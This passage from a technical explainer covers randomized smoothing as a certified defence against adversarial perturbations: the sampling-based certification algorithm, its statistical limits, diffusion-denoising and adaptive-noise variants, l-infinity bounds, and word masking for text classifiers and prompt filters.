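The transformation matters because p(x) is steep only near a tie. Its slope is at most about 0.4/σ, half the constant in a preliminary lemma by Salman and colleagues. Applying this bound directly with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of only 0.61.

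With several classes, the top class can lose votes while a rival gains them. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

More noise lowers the Lipschitz bound, but it also hides more of the image's content. With σ = 2, the smoothed version of the absolute-value network gives the positive class for every input. Even at x = 0, where the original network gives the negative class, the noise moves the input below −1 or above 1 about 62% of the time.

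### The algorithm

The exact probabilities are out of reach for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their certification procedure takes an input, a noise level σ and an acceptable failure probability α, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
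3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit p, a number that exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be new because a class can win a small vote by chance. If the class appears 99,100 times and α is 0.001, the lower limit is about 0.990, which gives the radius of 1.16 for σ = 0.5.

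A separate procedure predicts a class without certifying a radius. It usually needs far fewer noisy copies of the input, and it returns the most frequent class only if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The guarantee holds however the base classifier was trained, but the radius is useful only if it labels noisy images correctly. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an l2 length of about 194, or 167 times the radius of 1.16. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues add noise during training.

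### What the certificate guarantees

Unlike a deterministic certificate, a randomized smoothing certificate can be false because of an unlucky sample. If each certificate has at most an α = 0.001 probability of being false, certifying 10,000 images produces at most ten false certificates on average. Repeating the procedure on one image and keeping the largest radius can raise the probability of a false certificate above α.

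Unlike a CLEVER score, the certificate stays valid even if the samples miss a small, steep region, because a region that noise rarely reaches has little influence on the smoothed classifier. Suppose we change the absolute-value network to answer "negative" between 3.0001 and 3.0002. The input x = 3 now has an adversarial example just over 0.0001 away. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier's radius falls only from 2 to about 1.85.

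The certificate therefore protects only users who deploy the smoothed classifier. The original network still has its adversarial example.

Cohen and colleagues point out that even then, an attacker could bring the vote close to a tie with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius, so that the prediction procedure would usually abstain. On unaltered ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% with 10,000.

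Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card, while predicting its class from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. A 1-Lipschitz network can predict and certify in a single run. Zhang and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for real-time use.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same class, the lower confidence limit is α^(1/n), which is below 1. The table shows the resulting maximum radius for α = 0.001.

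| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ | 2.17 |

A network that gives every input the same class is stable at any distance, but 100,000 copies certify it only to 3.8σ.

### Abstentions and attacks

An abstention does not show that an adversarial example exists. Suppose the top class has probability 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.10. The certification procedure abstains because 0.45 is below 1/2, and its test treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to one other class. But with σ = 0.5, the formula for several classes gives a radius of 0.29, so the decision is stable within that radius.

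Proving that an adversarial example exists still requires producing one. For an ordinary network, anyone can check a proposed example by running the network once on the original input and once on the perturbed input. The smoothed classifier's decision has to be estimated, so the check takes many runs and leaves a small chance of error.

Salman and colleagues designed an attack on smoothed classifiers that averages the class probabilities over several noisy copies of the input and uses PGD to lower the correct class's average. With one copy per step, the attack was weaker than attacking the base network directly, but it improved with more copies, up to about 128. Using the attack in training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

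### ImageNet and diffusion models

Removing the noise before classification avoids training a special classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover pictures from noisy versions. The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier, so the smoothing proof applies unchanged.

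A diffusion model takes as input an image multiplied by √a, plus noise with standard deviation √(1 − a), where a depends on the noise stage. Carlini and colleagues choose the stage where (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiply the noisy image by √a. For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, a is 0.8.

They run the denoiser only once per noisy copy, although generating a new image takes many steps. One step takes much less computation and also led to more accurate classification. They suspect that further steps lose information about the original image, because each adds new noise.

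The following table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at five l2 radii. DRT is a training method for smoothed classifiers from 2021.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| DRT | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Carlini and colleagues say that their method beats every earlier defense up to radius 2, but in their own table DRT is ahead from radius 1.5 onward, slightly at first and by about 10 points at radius 3. At radius 1, their certified accuracy of 54.3% is far above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues certify deterministically with LipNeXt, although Carlini and colleagues' classifier used extra training data.

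Each figure comes from the best noise level for that radius, so the figures in a row come from more than one classifier. At the noise level used for radii 2 and 3, Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier gets only 60.0% of unaltered images right, while the classifier inside it gets 88.6% right without noise.

Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, an l2 change of 0.5 alters each number by only a third of a brightness step.

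*DiffSmooth* (2023) also uses a diffusion model and adds a second, local round of smoothing after denoising. It reports higher certified robustness than the methods it compares against.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images allow more noise than others, but letting σ depend on the input can invalidate the proof, because an attacker might move the image to a point where the classifier uses a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. Its method chooses σ with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius, and certifies the smaller of the two radii. The chances of error in the two certificates add up.

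The ImageNet experiments compare this method with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise. All methods use diffusion denoising and 10,000 noisy copies.

| Noise | No change | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
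| Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The entry for σ = 0.5 at radius 2 is zero because 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.6 at that noise level. Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than their method, but neither is good at both small and large radii.

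Other work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The size of this gain warrants caution, because without a proven limit on the approximation error, the radius would be an estimate, like a CLEVER score.

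### The l-infinity norm

An l2 radius of r implies an l-infinity radius of r/√d for an input with d values, and no proof that uses only the class probabilities under Gaussian noise can guarantee a larger one. A larger l-infinity ball has corners more than r away from x in l2 distance, and the classifier whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the direction from x to such a corner changes its decision there.

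For an ImageNet image with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible l-infinity radius is therefore 3.8/388, or about 2.5 brightness steps. For a CIFAR-10 image it is about 17.5 steps. This argument covers only Gaussian noise and does not rule out better certificates that use more information about the network.

Cohen and colleagues respond to a related worry about large images by noting that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose we enlarge an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels by repeating each pixel in a 4 × 4 block. Averaging each block divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so σ can be four times as large. The l2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √d, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. This argument is weaker when the extra pixels contain fine detail that the classifier needs.

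The conversion gave competitive results at small radii. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 per value and 38.2% of ImageNet images at 1/255. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly higher than the 66.0% that α,β-CROWN proved at the same radius for the standard-width network in the verification competition, but α,β-CROWN's proofs involve no sampling error.

### Text

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, but smoothing can use other kinds of randomness. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of smoothing that also covers discrete data. It uses the change in the distribution of noisy inputs to bound how much a vote can change.

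For text, we can hide words at random. Suppose each word stays visible with probability q, independently of the others, and an attacker replaces r words. If all the replaced words happen to be hidden, the classifier receives the same input as before and gives the same answer. This happens with probability (1 − q)^r, so the attack can change at most a share 1 − (1 − q)^r of the votes. If the top class starts with probability p, its majority is safe when

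p − 1 + (1 − q)^r > 1/2.

With p = 0.99, this certifies the following numbers of replaced words, whatever the length of the text.

| Share of words visible | Replacements certified |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 5% | 13 |

To protect against six replacements, a classifier must give the same answer 99% of the time from only a tenth of the words. This may be possible when identifying the topic of a long article, but it is unlikely when classifying a short question.

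Replacing six words in a 100-word passage, with a vocabulary of 30,000, can produce more than 10³⁵ texts, far too many to test one by one. The proof covers these replacements but not insertions or deletions, which shift the positions of all the words after them. The certificate therefore does not apply to an attacker who can add a paragraph to a prompt.

A language model that writes long answers also has no single class to vote on. The method better suits a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful. Even then, the certificate may guarantee the same decision after a word replacement that should change it, such as "never" for "always", in which case the filter gets one of the two prompts wrong.
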